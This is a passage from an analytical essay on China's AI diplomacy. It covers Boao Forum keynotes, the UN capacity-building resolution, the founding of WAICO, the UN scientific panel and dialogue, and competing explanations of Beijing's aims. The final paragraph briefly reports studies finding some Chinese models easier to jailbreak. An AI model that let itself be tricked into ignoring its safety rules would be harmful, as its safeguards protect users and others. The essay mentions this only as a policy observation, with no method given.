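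Yet at that same meeting Ding spoke about AI governance at some length. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that, when answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum's founder, he compared AI to a car that no one can safely accelerate without brakes. According to the official account from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he also wanted the UN to play "a central role" in making rules for AI, and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity. This call for UN-centred AI governance is more direct than anything in the Boao keynotes or Xi's Shanghai address. Ding's remarks and Li's speech in Dalian show that Chinese leaders do discuss AI risk in front of business audiences. An economic audience therefore does not explain the keynotes' silence on risk well, though it could explain their emphasis on growth and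 why AI appears in the passages on innovation.

Because Ding gave his answers in January 2025, they make it less likely that the leadership simply became more worried between Zhao's speech and Li's warning. That explanation is still possible, since the warning came three months after the speech, in a year when AI was advancing quickly.

The speaker's office may matter as well. Zhao runs the legislature, while Li directs the ministries that regulate AI. Zhao's 2026 keynote reflects his job in a full paragraph on China's legal system, with a count of 310 laws in force and a list of five that his committee had recently passed or amended. He could have discussed rules for AI there but did not. Ding also counts against this explanation, because he is a vice premier who ranks below Zhao, yet he said a lot about AI governance when Schwab asked. The speeches give only mild support to the inference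 that office matters.

China also has a separate event for the subject, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 2024 theme was "governing AI for good and for all", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). With that conference coming in July, a speechwriter has less reason to devote a paragraph to AI governance in March. The contrast between Zhao's sentence and Xi's address fits this explanation well, but no text shows that anyone saved material for Shanghai. Li did not hold material back in Dalian, little more than three weeks before Xi spoke.

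The last explanation is that officials habitually repeat a leader's initiative by name wherever they speak, without having to explain it. At a meeting on cybersecurity standards in November 2023, Gao Lin, who headed a bureau of China's internet regulator, suggested ways to put the AI initiative into practice. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, these included making the initiative part of international exchanges and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions".

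Zhao's 2024 sentence seems to come from this habit. He placed it where Xi had placed the original announcement, at the end of a passage on innovation and next to scientific cooperation, and he described AI's development with the same three adjectives in a slightly different order. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) published a summary of a side meeting at the Belt and Road forum that also uses these adjectives, with "healthy" in place of "sound". The English name in the 2024 keynote, "Global Initiative for AI Governance", also matches the translation of Xi's speech rather than the document's title, though this reflects the translators' choices more than Zhao's.

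Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct support in the wording, at least for 2024. It also partly resolves the puzzle, because Xi launched the initiative in only two sentences. But Gao was advising people who write technical standards, and there is no sign that the top leaders' speechwriters had to follow his advice. Ding left the initiative out in 2025, and Zhao dropped Xi's three adjectives when he brought it back in 2026.

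## What China did, and how others read the message

China has done a good deal to carry out the AI initiative, though Zhao may have named it out of habit. Between the 2024 keynote and the end of 2026, China got a resolution on AI adopted by the UN General Assembly, issued several action plans and founded an international organisation in Shanghai. Most of this work concerns developing countries' access to AI, with much less on testing or human control.

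### The 2024 resolution and the plans that followed

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote on 1 July 2024, three months after Zhao's first promise. "Capacity-building" here means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. China proposed the resolution and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

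The United States also supported the Chinese resolution. An American resolution that March had put more weight on personal data, human rights and monitoring AI for risks. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China acted because the AI gap between the developed North and the developing South was widening. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, he also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Fu therefore linked AI to the UN, which Zhao never did at Boao. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so supporting this one committed governments to little.

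China then set up a group of friends for AI capacity-building with about eighty countries and UN bodies, and chairs it jointly with Zambia. The group holds seminars and other events, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

In his Shanghai address of July 2026, Xi listed what China had done since he proposed the AI initiative: the resolution, an action plan on capacity-building, the "AI Plus" initiative on international cooperation, and WAICO. All four are mainly about access and cooperation. Safety has a larger place in some documents he left out. The thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Li Qiang unveiled in July 2025, calls for joint work on AI safety as well as on computing and data standards. The 2026 conference produced two more plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according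 to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more countries signed on 31 July. By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members.

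SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them. Sixteen are in Asia, counting Russia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). None belongs to the European Union or the G7. The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Pakistan but not India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore, so some of the largest economies in Boao's region have stayed out.

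Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The main rules are these:

- WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with suppliers, support training and research, and bring members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards into line.
- A Council takes the decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could carry a vote.
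- Members pay dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other outsiders, provided that it does not distort the organisation's purposes.
- Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

None of these functions includes inspecting AI systems or punishing members that break rules. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles one day, but for now it will probably produce training, projects and shared standards.

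The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, at a session that Zhao Leji chaired, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Zhao had twice promised at Boao to implement the AI initiative, and the ratification was a concrete step towards doing so. Three days later the foreign ministry called China the first country to ratify and said it was still working to get the organisation running. WAICO still needed two more ratifications, so Xi's statement in July that it had "come into being" was premature.

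Zhao did not mention WAICO, the international AI organisation China was about to found, in his March 2026 keynote. Li had proposed it eight months earlier, and the signing was less than four months away.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss what to do about them, and neither body can make law.

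China has backed both. It voted for the panel's forty members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the UN record, while American allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favor. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The United States objected even though two of the experts on the secretary-general's list were American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

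The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. China's representative, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building. Jia also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides* (2026).

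China's priorities were not unusual among governments. In consultations for the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing and summary from an expert meeting that July. China later hosted a smaller event on AI and human development with the UN, in Xi'an on 20 and 21 August. The UN's deputy secretary-general spoke there, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026).

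By November 2026 the panel had begun publishing short briefs on particular themes, and the Dialogue's second meeting had been set for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it, and must also find "common understandings" among governments before September 2027, when the UN reviews its 2024 agreement on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact. This will be difficult. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs of the first meeting reported that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further meeting, while the panel's members serve until February 2029.

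The American position has hardened since 2024, when Washington supported China's resolution. The United States voted against the panel and sent only working-level officials to Geneva. Basu notes that the diplomatic part of the Trump administration's AI plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Washington cooperates with other countries on AI in groups that it leads. One of these is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit.

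### Does a Shanghai organisation fit a UN-centred order?

WAICO is not a UN agency. Its agreement describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its functions is to promote "convergence" with the UN's work on AI. When Beijing proposed WAICO, it said the organisation would complement the UN, which it described as the "main channel", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). In the summer of 2026 Fu Cong again promised to work through the UN on major questions of AI governance (China Daily (2026)). Guterres has called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

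Critics object that China controls too much of the project for it to count as support for the UN. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from a Slovak research institute, includes comments from Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. He says Beijing uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. On this view, members will get used to China's approach in Shanghai and then promote it in more influential places. Basu similarly expects China to use WAICO to agree positions that members then take to the UN.

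The UN-centred formula does not rule out other organisations, and many exist outside the UN without threatening it, so WAICO loosely fits the formula. It fits less well with the AI initiative, in which China promised to support discussions within the UN on setting up an institution. China instead proposed WAICO at its own conference, invited states to sign and based it in Shanghai. The critics' prediction about bloc positions is plausible, but WAICO has barely started work, so there is no record of its members voting together at the UN on its advice. The negotiations before September 2027 will be an early test of that prediction.

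### Does China lead the world in AI?

The English text of Zhao's 2026 keynote describes China as "leading the world" in AI, but the Chinese text places it only in the front ranks, which the evidence supports better.

Computing capacity is the clearest evidence against a Chinese lead. According to Brookings, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Individual sites differ even more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

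The strongest publicly available AI models are American, but China is close behind. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that recent Chinese releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approach the quality of the American models at a fraction of the price. China has its strongest claim to lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish them. García Herrero sees a strategy to make Chinese systems the default in poorer countries, though it earns the companies very little because nobody can charge much for a model that others can run themselves.

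Application is harder to compare across countries. Xinhua counts more than 6,200 Chinese AI companies and a core industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, but it gives no figures for other countries, and its own description is "a global leader". An August 2025 commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, credited China with deploying AI at scale but conceded that the United States led in basic research and advanced chips.

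The Boao Forum's 2026 annual report describes the centre of AI development as gradually shifting from Europe and the United States to Asia. Yet China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* (2026), which reports this, also cites a 28 percent share for Asian firms among the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. In a clip in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, President Trump says, "We are leading China by a lot." His claim is about right for computing power but overstates the US lead in models.

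### What the press and the Forum's guests took from the speeches

Bloomberg led its report of the 2023 keynote with Li Qiang's description of China as an "anchor for world peace" and his optimism about the economy. The version in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, does not mention AI, and neither did Li. It notes that Chinese leaders had used earlier meetings to announce major steps in opening the financial system, which is the kind of news financial journalists hope to hear at Boao. A sentence supporting an existing AI policy is unlikely to make headlines alongside such announcements.

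Chinese state media also treated AI mainly as an economic story. China Daily (2025) led its report on Ding's speech with innovation and growth and quoted his prediction about AI. Xinhua's short 2024 item on Zhao's innovation passage was an exception because it gave the AI initiative half of its main paragraph.

Guests at the 2025 Forum said more about governance than Ding did. One panel discussed how to balance applying AI with governing it. On the day of the keynote, Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher who sat on a UN advisory body for AI, said nearly 200 countries and regions should decide the technology's future, rather than a handful. His view is close to the AI initiative's demand for a wider say, although he did not present it as a reply to Ding.

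Much of the discussion was about the United States, which had added dozens of Chinese organisations, including a leading AI institute, to its export restrictions that week. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, called the restrictions "unwise" and said they had spurred Chinese investment. Zhao Fengtao, the deputy head of China's aid agency, complained of "technological monopolies and digital hegemony". In 2026 Yu Xiaohui, the head of a Chinese government research academy, recommended that Southeast Asian countries use China's open-source models to build systems in their own languages, and saw room for regional cooperation on standards. In these reports, the speakers worry most about who gets access to AI and on whose terms.

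### How outsiders explain China's AI diplomacy

Neither Basu nor the three CEIAS experts mention the Boao keynotes; their evidence comes from Shanghai, the UN and China's projects abroad.

Some governments take China's offer to developing countries at face value. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, attributes WAICO's appeal to access to AI, citing Xi's promises in Shanghai. But she sees WAICO mostly as a way to package help that China already gives country by country, and doubts that all the announcements will lead to projects. Participants in the Brookings meeting were more critical, calling WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said that few African states had joined, which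 is hard to reconcile with the ten that signed on the first day.

Basu puts more weight on influence, arguing that China used to spread its approach by exporting networks and equipment, and now also wants to rewrite the rules so that AI governance abroad favours state control over individual rights. Basu cites China's work at the UN, its training programmes and the precedent of internet governance, where censorship and shutdowns have spread well beyond China. Basu concedes that many governments adopted those practices for domestic reasons, and that developing countries had not endorsed China's vision wholesale. Basu also writes that they had not backed China's new institutions, but the essay appeared in May 2026, two months before the WAICO signing.

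Signing is still weak evidence of agreement with Beijing. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, which looks more like an attempt to keep access to both groups. An offer can also help both the recipient and the giver. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* pointed out in 2023 that closing the AI gap could bring China economic gains and strengthen its leadership among developing countries.

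American export controls are another common explanation. Digital Watch pointed to the chip curbs that came a day before the AI initiative, but the timing proves little, because officials are unlikely to have written the whole text overnight. The initiative's objection to "exclusive groups" and Jia's remarks about choosing AI products freely are better evidence. Just Security, an American law and policy site, similarly reads China's 2025 action plan as part of an effort to present itself as the champion of cooperation, which developed in opposition to those controls. The controls explain the complaints about barriers well, but they only partly explain the training places and the UN resolution, since China was asking for cooperation on AI at Boao in 2021, before the chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

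The evidence of a growing concern with safety comes mostly from leaders' statements, above all Li's warning in Dalian and Xi's call in Shanghai to keep AI under human control. The experts at the Brookings meeting disagreed about how far this concern goes. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. WAICO could provide a practical test of this concern. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones, and suggests that the organisation could help by encouraging stricter testing.
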